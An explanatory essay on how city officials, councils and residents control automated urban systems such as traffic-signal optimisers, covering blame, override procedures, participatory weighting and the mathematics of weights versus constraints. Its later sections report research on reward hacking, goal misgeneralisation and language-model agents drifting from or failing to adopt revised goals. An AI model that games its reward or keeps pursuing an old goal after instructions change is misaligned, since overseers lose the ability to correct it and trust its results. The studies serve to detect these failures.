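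The same argument applies to goals. The supplier's recommended weights can be treated as the proposal, and E as the chance that somebody at the council works out what different weights would do. If the defaults are fairly good, the council will probably keep them, and the supplier will have real authority over the city's priorities. But the council has more to gain from studying a weight than from studying a single change of the lights, which is an important point in favour of the defenders of goal-setting. In the full model, this gain is (1 − αe)B, so it rises with the stakes, which are far higher for a weight.

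### Who takes the blame

An official with little real authority may still have to answer for the results. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold a person responsible who had limited control over an automated system. The nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

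One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission recognised that the problems were systemic, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but argues that attention to their mistakes obscured the part played by the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring trouble with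 the plant's filters.

Green gives a more recent example from city government. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility than the investigators, because they had chosen to deploy such a system.

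In a city's traffic department, the person most exposed to blame would probably be the signal engineer, who follows someone else's instructions to enter a weight from a menu the supplier designed. The councillor's case is less clear. The operators Elish describes had almost no say over the plant they ran, whereas a council chooses what to buy, and voters expect politicians to answer for things they did not personally do. Blaming the councillor is unfair only to the extent that she could not have found out what the system was doing or could not have changed it.

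### Cugurullo's zero-sum argument

The broadest version of the sceptical case comes from urban studies. In *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities*, Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues (2023) contrast older "smart city" technology, which gathered information for people to act on, with systems that act on it themselves. One example is the *city brain*, a large platform that manages services such as transport and safety in real time and chooses traffic strategies independently of humans. They call autonomy "a zero-sum game". Cugurullo applied this to city government in The Conversation's *AI could make cities autonomous*, writing that "as the autonomy of AI grows, ours decreases".

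This is true of any single decision, because either the official makes it or the system does, but it is too strong as a claim about control in general. When FUSION replaces SCOOT, staff at the control centre don't lose the timing decisions, because software was already making them. The new software can choose from more options and the engineers can set more weights, so both gain something. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the official who decides one case in five gets much more of what she wants with the system than without it. Whether she has more control depends on whether control means making the decisions or getting the results she wants.

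Cugurullo and his colleagues qualify the claim. An urban AI's decisions still reflect earlier human decisions through the data it learned from, and they regard a city run by AI as an open question. Cugurullo also stresses that AI is not escaping anyone's control, because people are making conscious political choices to hand these decisions over. If officials chose to delegate, they exercised control at least once, and the remaining dispute is whether they can take the decisions back.

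### Delegation is ordinary in government

Defenders of goal-setting can reply that all government works the way the sceptics describe. A minister signs hundreds of documents that civil servants wrote, and few people conclude that the civil servants have taken control. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive's decisions. They consider delegation useful because it frees the superior's attention for matters where it is more useful.

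Their paper also explains how someone can accept most proposals and stay in control. Under what they call *contingent delegation*, the subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can evaluate the results afterwards and reverse them at a cost. Suppose a poor choice loses the city either 1 or 10, and reversing it costs 3. A sensible official reverses only the choices that lose 10. She would look passive most of the time, but she would step in whenever it was worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole similarly describe a superior who builds a reputation for intervening only in important matters. She knowingly lets a minor proposal stand even though overruling it would be slightly better, which they call "different from rubber-stamping".

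The reply is right that counting decisions is a poor way to measure control. An official who accepts 95 per cent of a system's proposals may have full control or none, depending on whether she would notice a large loss and could realistically reverse it.

Still, the comparison with civil servants makes the software look better than it should. In the model, the main benefit of delegation is that subordinates work harder to find good options when they don't expect their superior to overrule them. An optimiser searches just as hard when an engineer checks its work, so an official who stops checking saves time but gets no extra effort from the software, though the supplier's staff might work harder. A minister can also ask a civil servant why the department preferred one scheme to another and expect an answer in ordinary words, which the officials in Santoro's city could not get.

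A traffic weight is a favourable case for the defenders because it is easy to reverse. If pedestrians are waiting too long, an engineer can enter a different number, and the main risk is that nobody at the council finds out about the waits. Zenith's officials would find a mistake much more expensive to correct, because the city would already have spent its repair budget in the wrong neighbourhoods by the time they noticed the pattern.

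## The case for giving control to institutions and residents

Officials can control little if they discover a bad objective only after the city has spent the money. Some writers conclude that a city should settle the main questions before it switches a system on, relying on written procedures, elected councils, public boards and the people the system affects rather than on a single official. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that work on oversight usually concerns the professional who operates a system. Ji also asks whether the person affected by a decision can "understand, question, and reshape" it.

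### Approval before adoption

After surveying oversight policies, Green proposed what he calls *institutional oversight* for high-stakes algorithms. An agency first writes a report justifying the algorithm, and then the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may use it.

The report must answer two questions, the first of which is whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green rules out uses such as facial recognition and predictive policing, because greater accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, the agency weighs how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the particular task and is open to outside inspection, and the standard of proof rises with the harm a mistake could do. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can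 rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement might even make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds the algorithm only if experiments show that it helps them.

The first description fits traffic signals fairly well, since nobody needs to use discretion over two extra seconds of green light, but it is harder to apply to a decision to stop somebody's benefits.

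The agency must then show that its planned oversight will work. Green wants developers to test how well people and the algorithm work together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the practitioners who will use it. After adoption, the agency keeps checking, for example for racial disparities in the cases where staff override the algorithm. When Green wrote, no policy required such tests before deployment. A city could test goal-setting in the same way by showing councillors two sets of weights and asking them to predict who would wait longer under each. If they could not do so even with the supplier's forecasts, the council would have reason to doubt, before signing a contract, that its members could control the system by setting its weights.

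Green's example for the second stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed a surveillance technology ordinance in 2018. A city department that wants such technology must send the City Council a report on its uses, impacts and how the department would govern it. The council publishes the report, discusses it at an open meeting and votes. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, take public comments and explain how the final rule responds to them, as they already do for regulations.

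Green expects this to change who answers for mistakes. After a wrongful decision, people would ask whether the agency should have adopted the algorithm, and the agency's leaders would find it harder to blame an employee for failing at a task nobody had shown to be possible. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* gives another reason to scrutinise automation in advance. Soldiers and civil servants restrain a US president partly because they can resist abuses, and replacing them with AI systems could weaken that restraint. City staff can also refuse improper instructions, though the stakes at a road junction are much lower.

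Green's procedure covers the decision to adopt an algorithm, but an engineer can change FUSION's weights long after the vote. A council using the procedure to control FUSION's priorities would also have to approve a range for each weight or ask to see every significant change.

### Santoro's guardrails

Santoro proposes such limits, set in advance, as the remedy for cities like his imaginary one. He calls them *guardrails* and describes four kinds.

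- *Objective-function guardrails* limit what the system may optimise. A traffic platform might have to balance efficiency with equity, so that it cannot keep improving the city's average by making one neighbourhood worse off.
- *Data guardrails* govern what the system learns from. The city records where its data came from, restricts sensitive attributes and proxies for them, and periodically checks the data for bias or drift.
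- *Deployment guardrails* determine when the system may act alone. Some results might go to a person for review, and the city might limit fully automated decisions where the stakes are high.
- *Retraining and monitoring guardrails* apply once the system is running. Declining performance leads to a review, staff must report and investigate harm, and the system pauses automatically if its results leave the expected range.

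In the Zenith story, an equity constraint might have kept repair money from drifting towards neighbourhoods that were already doing well. A data guardrail could have caught the patrol records that reinforced the platform's own predictions.

Santoro divides the work among several institutions. Legislatures and regulators set the basic prohibitions and transparency duties, and city leaders turn them into policies for each use. Purchasing departments enforce the policies by awarding a contract only after the supplier has shown how its product implements them. This would give a small city some of the influence that Transport for London gets from its own engineers, provided the city can find someone able to judge what the supplier shows.

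Santoro's *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* presents good governance as a matter of early design choices rather than human override, although he says that guardrails make oversight meaningful and do not replace it. Early design works for harms that somebody foresaw, but for the rest, a city needs a way to interrupt a system that is already running.

### The Right-to-Override

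In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, Mushkani (2025) designed a procedure for overriding automated control of electricity, public buildings and traffic signals. Laws and standards already require that someone be able to stop certain systems, but Mushkani argues that they rarely specify who outside the operating organisation can do so, on what evidence, and what should run instead.

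The procedure starts with *monitors*, which are measurements of how the system is treating people. They cover unequal harm, the predicted rate of hazards, the minutes in a day when a group loses accessible service, and the general quality of service. The measure of unequal harm is a ratio:

D = (harm to the group ÷ the group's baseline) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their baseline)

In a power shortage, the harm is the electricity that customers needed but did not get, and the baseline is their demand. If customers with medical needs lose 6 per cent of what they need while everyone else loses 5 per cent, D is 1.2.

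Each monitor has a threshold, and crossing it justifies an override. Mushkani's illustrative defaults are a D of 1.2, one predicted hazard per 10,000 hours, and 30 minutes of lost accessibility per day. Each city would replace these with its own figures after public deliberation.

An override puts the system into a *fallback state*, a simpler way of running that engineers have tested in drills and simulations. Traffic signals would change to fixed timings, with a pedestrian stage in every cycle, no more than 60 seconds of red for pedestrians, and priority for buses on chosen routes. Occupied buildings would stay between 20 and 24°C. An electricity network would rotate power cuts between areas, limit how unequally they affect different groups, and exempt clinics and lifts.

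Three levels of authority can order an override:

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| 2 | A designated municipal controller | A monitor of equity, accessibility or service quality past its threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | A standing civic board with community members | Material, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

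Any resident may request an override, but only the municipal controller or the board can order one at the second or third level. Each override produces a public notice, a log and a report afterwards. A board that imposes a hold must also require a plan to fix the problem.

Before launch, operators and community groups rehearse scenarios together, and the software runs in *shadow mode*, calculating its decisions without carrying them out. The municipality then decides publicly whether to go ahead.

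The design is ambiguous about whether a person must decide to pause the system. In Mushkani's policy text, a controller or a board makes that decision. In the accompanying algorithm, the fallback starts as soon as a monitor crosses its threshold, and the review follows. The automatic version is faster, but the people who chose the threshold would have made the real decision months earlier.

### Three simulations

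Mushkani tested the idea on three simulated services, using only synthetic data. A steering group of municipal staff and community organisations helped choose the monitors and fallbacks, but it supplied no operating records and did not endorse any of the numerical thresholds.

The traffic simulation used a grid of 16 junctions and a controller designed to maximise throughput. The override took effect when the median wait for pedestrians near sensitive sites passed 60 seconds, or when buses became too irregular. The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the mean delay to vehicles rose from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds. The average deviation from the intended spacing between buses fell from 1.59 to 0.87 minutes.

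Older people were using a community centre in the building until ten in the evening, but the heating turned down at eight. The override removed their two hours of discomfort and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours, about 1 per cent of the building's energy use.

In the power shortage, the network had to cut 76.51 megawatt-hours with or without the override. The original controller took 49.72 megawatt-hours from customers with medical or accessibility needs, which gave a D of 5.61. The fallback took only 14.22 from this protected group and reduced D to 0.69. General customers' losses more than doubled, from 26.78 to 62.29 megawatt-hours, so relative to demand they now lost about 45 per cent more than the protected group. A city may want this shift when some customers depend on medical equipment, but it goes well beyond equal treatment, and a monitor that checks only for harm to the protected group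 would not flag it.

These results support the fallback states more than the institutions around them. The simulations included no board meetings or human controllers weighing evidence, so they could not test whether people would use the powers promptly or sensibly. The traffic fallback also limits how long pedestrians face a red light, so the rule itself almost guarantees a shorter wait. Mushkani compared the fallback with a controller built for throughput. A defender of goal-setting would also want a comparison with the same controller giving more weight to pedestrians, since that change might have produced a similar gain without any override.

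Mushkani also gives a proof that cumulative inequality stays within the cap while the fallback is active. The proof does not cover the ordinary system, so residents lack this protection before somebody triggers the override and after it expires. Even during the fallback, the proof needs a further assumption, for example that the two groups' demand rises and falls together. Suppose a protected group needs 90 units of electricity in the evening and 10 in the morning, while everyone else needs 10 and then 90. If the network cuts all supplies by half in the evening and not at all in the morning, both groups lose the same share in each period, but over the two periods the protected group loses 45 of its 100 units and the others lose 5, a ratio of nine.

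### Letting affected people set the weights

Mushkani's residents can ask for a system to stop, but they do not choose its goals when it is running normally. The fullest test of that stronger kind of participation took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that arranges for volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, each sometimes handling more than 100 donations a day, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build an algorithm that recommends who should get each donation.

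The first task was to turn each participant's priorities into weights. Participants saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the weeks since the last donation, and chose one from each pair. Software then estimated the weights that best explained the choices:

Score = β₁ · (travel time) + β₂ · (poverty rate) + β₃ · (weeks since last donation) + …

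Each β is a weight specific to one participant, and a higher score means a recipient is more suitable. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 23 people who began, 15 completed every individual session and compared the two versions. Ten preferred the weights the software inferred, and five preferred the rules they wrote.

For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the *Borda rule* combines the rankings. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place earns one and last place earns none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points because it is near the top of both lists, while A gets two and C gets one.

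The participants chose to divide the votes unequally, giving on average 46 per cent to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 per cent of the votes. A dispatcher still made the final choice from the 12 highest-ranked recipients, and nearly all the participants approved of that.

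Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, on which 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one organisation gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The median journey fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, and the median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent.

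These are good results, but they do not isolate the effect of participation. The study compared the algorithm with dispatchers working from memory, who tended to choose organisations they had used recently. An algorithm with weights from the three staff members alone might have done nearly as well. The charity had also not yet used the system.

The staff learned things from the process that they could not have learned from a simulation. They found that some volunteers cared as much about recipients' needs as about short drives, though the staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. They also found that their colleagues disagreed about how much poverty should count. One staff member prioritised poverty and income when she wrote rules in the abstract, but travel time when she compared particular recipients. A council might therefore get different answers about traffic weights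 depending on how it asked residents.

Later work has not yet produced a municipal equivalent. 412 Food Rescue has since used a feature called Suggested Nonprofits, and Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes asking dispatch teams, rather than residents, how to improve it. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee agrees on a few goals, such as inclusion or support for newcomers, and an algorithm counts these goals alongside members' votes when it divides funding. That is closer to public business, but a committee awarding grants has far more time than a controller running traffic lights. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) still uses WeBuildAI to illustrate collective decisions, and acknowledges that its own work "does not implement collective governance". It does suggest that people who contribute separate models could exert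 influence by withdrawing them if they object to how somebody uses the system.

### Speed, representation and responsibility

A civic board is too slow for many of the harms Mushkani describes. The simulated power shortage lasted a day and would probably have ended before a board could meet. The engineer and the controller can act sooner, but they are officials, so residents' influence in an emergency depends on the thresholds they helped choose beforehand. Boards are better suited to harms that build over months, like the drift of repair money in Santoro's city. A 30-day hold would at least stop further spending while somebody looked for the cause, though Mushkani does not specify whether the board could renew it.

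It is also hard to know whom the participants represent. Everyone in the Pittsburgh group was white except for one Asian participant, and the people who ate the food took no part. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for these clients, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. They recognised the problem and planned to recruit more widely. Elected councils have a clearer mandate, though a resident who works evenings may be unable to attend the open meeting that Green's model requires. Cities also have no accepted standard for adequate participation, since current practice "lacks a shared ethos or set of principles", according to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). *The Right to AI* (2025) considered nine cases and still called it contested whether participation moves decision-making power or merely supports existing plans.

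Officials face the same difficulty with thresholds as with weights. Mushkani accepts that thresholds "encode value judgments". Somebody must decide which groups count as protected, and whether protected customers may lose 20 per cent more than others or 50 per cent more. Thresholds have one practical advantage over weights, because residents can argue about whether anyone should wait more than a minute to cross a road without first agreeing how many seconds of driving equal one second of walking. They would still need a forecast of how much the limit would burden other people.

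The most serious objection is that officials may lose responsibility without anyone else gaining it. If a council approves an algorithm based on an agency's report, the council and the agency can each hold the other responsible. A controller who ignores a breached threshold may say that the board could have acted, but the board may have no technical staff to investigate and no voters to answer to. Green's proposal handles this better than Mushkani's in one respect, because the agency's leaders must give their justification in writing before they get permission.

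Lee and colleagues describe what they call *mediated* participation, which would make responsibility clearer still. People build models of their priorities, but the organisation uses these as advice and keeps control of the final algorithm. The researchers think participants feel less empowered this way than when their models vote directly. In a city, however, a named official would still choose the weights, and residents could compare her choice with what they had asked for.

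## Whether changing a weight changes what the system does

Choosing a weight gives a named official or a group of residents control only if a different number would have changed the lights. When software picks the best-scoring option from a list, the size of a change to a weight often doesn't match the size of its effect, as a small invented example shows.

### A junction with three plans

Suppose the software at one junction can choose between three plans for the traffic lights. For each plan, it predicts the average delay per vehicle and the average wait per pedestrian.

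| Plan | Vehicle delay | Pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 90 seconds |
| B | 38 seconds | 70 seconds |
| C | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |

Plan A favours drivers, C favours pedestrians and B is a compromise. The software carries out the plan with the lowest score:

Score = w × (vehicle delay) + (1 − w) × (pedestrian wait)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1, and a higher w favours drivers. With the figures from the table, the scores are:

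- A: 20w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 70w
- B: 38w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 32w
- C: 50w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 10w

A beats C when 90 − 70w is less than 40 + 10w, or when w is above 50/80 (0.625). Below that, C wins. Moving from C to A saves each driver 30 seconds but delays each pedestrian by another 50, so A wins once a driver's second counts more than 1⅔ times as much as a pedestrian's.

| w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Plan chosen |
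|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 42.0 | C |
| 0.60 | 48.0 | 50.8 | 46.0 | C |
| 0.65 | 44.5 | 49.2 | 46.5 | A |
| 0.80 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 48.0 | A |

Raising w, the weight on vehicles, from 0.60 to 0.65 increases the average pedestrian wait from 40 seconds to 90. Tripling it from 0.20 to 0.60 changes nothing at the junction, so an official who did that first might reasonably conclude that the setting is harmless.

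She cannot get plan B by changing w. B beats A only when w is below about 0.526, and it beats C only when w is above about 0.714, so no value of w lets it beat both.

### Options that no weight selects

Engineers call an option *efficient* when no other option improves one goal without making another worse. Plans A, B and C are all efficient. On a graph of vehicle delay against pedestrian wait, the efficient options form a *trade-off curve*, or Pareto front. Choosing a weight is like setting a ruler at an angle and sliding it towards the curve until it touches a point. The ruler never touches a point in a dent, whatever its angle. On a straight line between A and C, a vehicle delay of 38 seconds corresponds to a pedestrian wait of 60 seconds. B has the same delay but a wait of 70 seconds, so it sits in a dent and no weight selects it.

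*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, explains that if every weight is above zero, the option with the best weighted sum is always efficient. However, weights can reach every efficient option only if the curve of efficient options is convex, meaning it has no dents. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the worst case, in which the curve bends the wrong way along its whole length and weights can select only the two extremes. Engineers have known about this problem for decades, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits Koski in 1985 and Das and Dennis in 1997 with pointing it out.

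Running plan A for 40 per cent of the time and C for the rest would give the same average vehicle delay as B, 38 seconds, and cut the average pedestrian wait from 70 seconds to 60. A defender of weights could therefore argue that B is not worth having. But pedestrians who arrived while A was running would still wait 90 seconds, and a council may care more about those long waits than about the average.

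Real systems usually have far more than three options, which makes most of the jumps smaller, though they can still be uneven. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) warns that evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced results. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) gives an example from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, based on a past case with 449 orders and 284 couriers. Raising the weight on late deliveries from 0.8 to 0.9 cut the total delay only from 288 to 285 minutes, while couriers' travel to the pick-up points rose from 633 to 668 minutes.

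### The same number in different units

Now suppose an engineer records pedestrian waits in minutes but leaves vehicle delay in seconds. The wait becomes 1.5 under plan A, about 1.17 under B and about 0.67 under C. Pedestrians wait as long as before, but their waits count for one-sixtieth as much in the score. The value of w at which the software switches from C to A falls from 0.625 to about 0.027. With w at 0.5, the software used to choose C and now chooses A.

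A competent engineer would probably notice this mistake, but a less obvious version happens whenever traffic changes. If rush hour doubles vehicle delay under every plan and doesn't change pedestrian waits, the switch moves to about 0.455. An official who leaves w at 0.5 all day then gets the pedestrians' plan at noon and the drivers' plan at 8:30 a.m., when children are walking to school, though she may believe she has set one policy for the whole day.

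Engineers can remove the units by rescaling each measure so that the best available plan scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The system then switches between A and C at a weight of 0.5, which is easier to explain to a councillor. But B scores 0.6 at every weight, and the system still never chooses it. The scale also depends on which plans are on the list, so a software update that adds a plan may change what a weight of 0.5 means.

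### Limits and thresholds

A constraint can select plan B, which no weight can. Suppose the council tells the software to minimise vehicle delay as long as pedestrians wait no more than 75 seconds on average. The limit rules out A, and B beats C because B's vehicle delay is 38 seconds and C's is 50. The limit also means the same thing in minutes as in seconds, as long as the engineer converts it correctly.

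Changing a constraint can also leave the software's choice the same or switch it abruptly. A constraint *binds* when it rules out the option the software would otherwise choose. A limit of 95 seconds doesn't bind here, so the software still chooses A. Any limit from 70 seconds up to just under 90 gives B, and any limit from 40 up to just under 70 gives C. No plan meets a limit below 40, so the software would need a separate rule for that case. If officials keep a weight as well, they also have to check it. With A ruled out and w at 0.65, the software would choose C, because B beats C only when w is above 0.714.

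If officials already know which limits they want, they don't need to map the whole trade-off curve, as *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* points out. They do need software that accepts limits. According to Ceyhan, Just Eat's live dispatch software can take weights or a strict order of priorities but has no setting for a limit on an objective.

The procedure that Toivio and colleagues designed for traffic signals uses two thresholds for each measure, one for the value the city wants and one for the worst value it would tolerate. A plan earns 1 on a measure if it reaches the desired value, 0 if it is at or beyond the tolerated one, and a proportionate score in between:

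Score on a measure = (tolerated − actual) ÷ (tolerated − desired)

A plan's overall score is its lowest score on any measure, and the software looks for the plan with the highest overall score. A very good result for drivers therefore can't make up for a very bad one for somebody else. In the invented example, if the best and worst figures are used as the desired and tolerated values, plan A scores 1 for vehicles and 0 for pedestrians, so its overall score is 0. Plan C also scores 0 overall. Plan B scores 0.4 on both measures, so it has the highest overall score.

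Toivio and colleagues tried this on a simulation of a junction in San Jose, California, using traffic data from the real one. They tuned the signals first to minimise average delay and then, separately, to minimise the share of vehicles that had to stop. These runs showed what was achievable on each measure and how much the other worsened. The team used the results to set desired and tolerated levels for a mixed policy. These were 20.7 and 25.4 seconds for delay, and 67.6 and 70 per cent for the share of vehicles stopping. The mixed policy produced results between the two extremes, as they had hoped.

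Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and Toivio and colleagues wrote that finding a more systematic way to tune them needs much further research. Their test covered only vehicles, so it could not show how the procedure would treat pedestrians.

### Controllers that learn

Researchers are also developing signal controllers that use *reinforcement learning*. The software tries actions in a simulation, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to act in ways that earn higher rewards. The city's goals determine how the reward is calculated, so if the city changes them, it normally has to train the controller again.

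In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, Adam and Schmidtner (2026) avoid this by varying the weight on buses during training. The finished controller takes the weight as an input, so an operator can change it at any time. They simulated 13 junctions in American cities and tried 11 weights from 0 to 1 at each.

At one New York junction, raising the bus weight from 0.3 to 0.7 had the intended effect. It cut the average bus delay from 16.6 to 11.3 seconds, while the delay to other traffic rose from 10.1 to 12.3 seconds. But at ten of the 13 junctions, about eight of the 11 settings could have been replaced by another that reduced the delay to buses or to other traffic without making the other worse. At one Chicago junction, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the delay to other traffic from 58.3 to 65.3 seconds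 without helping buses. The average bus delay went from 30.7 to 32.9 seconds, though the runs varied so much that this small rise may be chance.

Adam and Schmidtner conclude that operators should treat the weight as a "bounded knob", reserving high settings for exceptional cases, monitoring delays to other traffic and reversing the change if those delays pass a threshold. They also acknowledge that their controller adds up weighted goals, so it may miss efficient options, as happens with plan B at the invented junction.

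In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) let the user state priorities in ordinary words. A language model compares descriptions of two short stretches of simulated traffic and picks the one that serves those priorities better. The researchers use about 20,000 such judgements to train a second model, which calculates the rewards that the signal controller learns from. The language model made no clear choice in 44 per cent of cases, and the researchers discarded these.

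The researchers tested different instructions at a simulated junction with equal demand on both roads. When they asked for balance, almost equal amounts of traffic got through on each road. When they told the controller to "prioritise" the north-south road because of buses, that road carried 58 per cent of the traffic that got through. When they told it to "ensure" high throughput there because of possible emergency vehicles, the share was 77 per cent. Both instructions shifted traffic in the intended direction, but nobody had chosen either figure. A councillor who voted to "prioritise" a bus route might have had either one in mind, or neither. The researchers also had to experiment when they used numerical weights, trying nine before they found a good one in a separate comparison that balanced throughput against carbon emissions.

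### When the score improves and the street does not

A weight can work exactly as the arithmetic predicts and still fail to achieve the goal, because it multiplies a proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' classification of three kinds of error. *Misweighting* means that the formula includes the right things in the wrong proportions. An *ontological* error means that it measures the wrong thing, such as button presses instead of people at the kerb. A *scope* error means that it measures the right thing over too small an area or time. For example, Adam and Schmidtner's controller counts delay only within 250 metres of the stop line, so any queue beyond that does not affect the score.

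Adjusting the weights can fix only misweighting. For the other two problems, a higher weight may even make matters worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simulation in which software controls a group of automated cars joining a motorway and is rewarded mainly for the average speed of all vehicles. The software learns to stop its cars on the slip road and block it, which keeps motorway traffic fast because nobody else can get on. An official who responded to complaints by putting more weight on speed would increase the software's incentive to block the slip road.

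*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation that raises the measured score while making the true objective worse. Constraints can help. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaning agent found ways to score well without doing its job properly. A constraint aimed at those tricks removed them from its final behaviour and restored much of its real performance. But the researchers had to discover the tricks before they could forbid them, and a city has many more places to look for them than a small simulation.

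### Stated goals and pursued goals

A trained system may also pursue a different goal from the one in its reward, even when the reward is right. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses this problem, called *goal misgeneralisation*, separately from reward hacking. For example, a controller might be trained to help buses in a simulation where every bus uses the main road. It might learn to favour the main road instead, and its training score would not reveal the difference. It would then go on favouring the main road after the buses moved to another street.

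Officials who instruct a language model have no formula to read, so they can learn which trade-off it makes only by studying its decisions. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues show how to do this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), using written cases from emergency medicine. They told each model how much worse it was to miss an emergency than to send somebody to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is R times as bad, the model should refer anyone whose chance of having an emergency is above 1/(1 + R), which is about 9 per cent when R is 10. The researchers asked for each model's probability estimates separately from its recommendations, and used the two to calculate the ratio it was actually applying. A model that had been told 10 but referred patients only above 25 per cent would be applying a ratio of 3.

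Some models, including GPT-5.4, followed the stated ratio closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. Some smaller models hardly moved when they ran without step-by-step reasoning. When no ratio was given, the models' defaults varied widely. A benefits office that tells a model to treat a wrongly stopped payment as ten times worse than a missed overpayment could run the same check to find out whether the model does so.

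Changing an agent's goal while it is working brings another difficulty, because the agent can see its earlier actions. *Technical Report* (2025) found that all the language-model agents it tested tended to drift from their original goal during long tasks under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models in a simulated stock market. Most resisted direct pressure, but several drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

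One of their experiments closely resembles an official changing a city system's goal. An agent spent 15 rounds maximising profit, and then the researchers rewrote its main instructions to make it minimise emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, though the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually succeeded. In another experiment, newer agents took over from a weaker one ten rounds after the goal had changed. Most recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the inherited shares that had been bought to pursue the old one. These models date from 2025, and trading shares is very different from running a city. Still, the results give a city good reason to check what an agent does after its instructions change, including how it handles commitments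 left over from the old goal.

A language model that only passes instructions to an ordinary optimiser can misread them as well. In Just Eat's tests, when a user asked Ceyhan's system for the lowest possible delivery delay, it put a weight of 0.8 on delay. When the user asked it to go lower, it entered the same weights again, and on the next request it tried 0.9. It put delay strictly first only when the user named the technical method. Ceyhan calls this a "new interpretation risk" and wants the system to keep its settings visible so that users can correct them. That would help an operations manager who knew the method's name, but a councillor might not realise that anything had gone wrong.

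### What this means for the three views

Defenders of goal-setting can still argue that officials control outcomes through weights, but only if someone tests the weights first. Before changing w at the invented junction, an engineer could simulate a day's traffic at 20 different values and list the waits under each. The list would show that waits stay flat below 0.625 and jump just above it, and the official could see the same figures in an on-screen preview. Boston's school district has used simulation this way. Bertsimas and Delarue report in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* that the district used a simplified version of their model to compare the costs of several scenarios for its 2021 summer programme, then chose schools and assigned students to them.

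A simulation leaves out whatever its underlying model leaves out. Bertsimas and Delarue omitted families' preferences from their model, and say that policymakers have to weigh these separately. At a junction, the engineer would need to measure the waits again after the change, preferably with something other than the sensors that feed the optimiser.

Sceptics are right that an official can have a setting to adjust but no influence. If every value the supplier allows produces the same plan, her power over that junction is nominal, and a simulation can prove it. At the invented junction, she has a different problem between 0.60 and 0.65. She has a great deal of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but she lacks the knowledge to use it because she has no warning of what a change will do.

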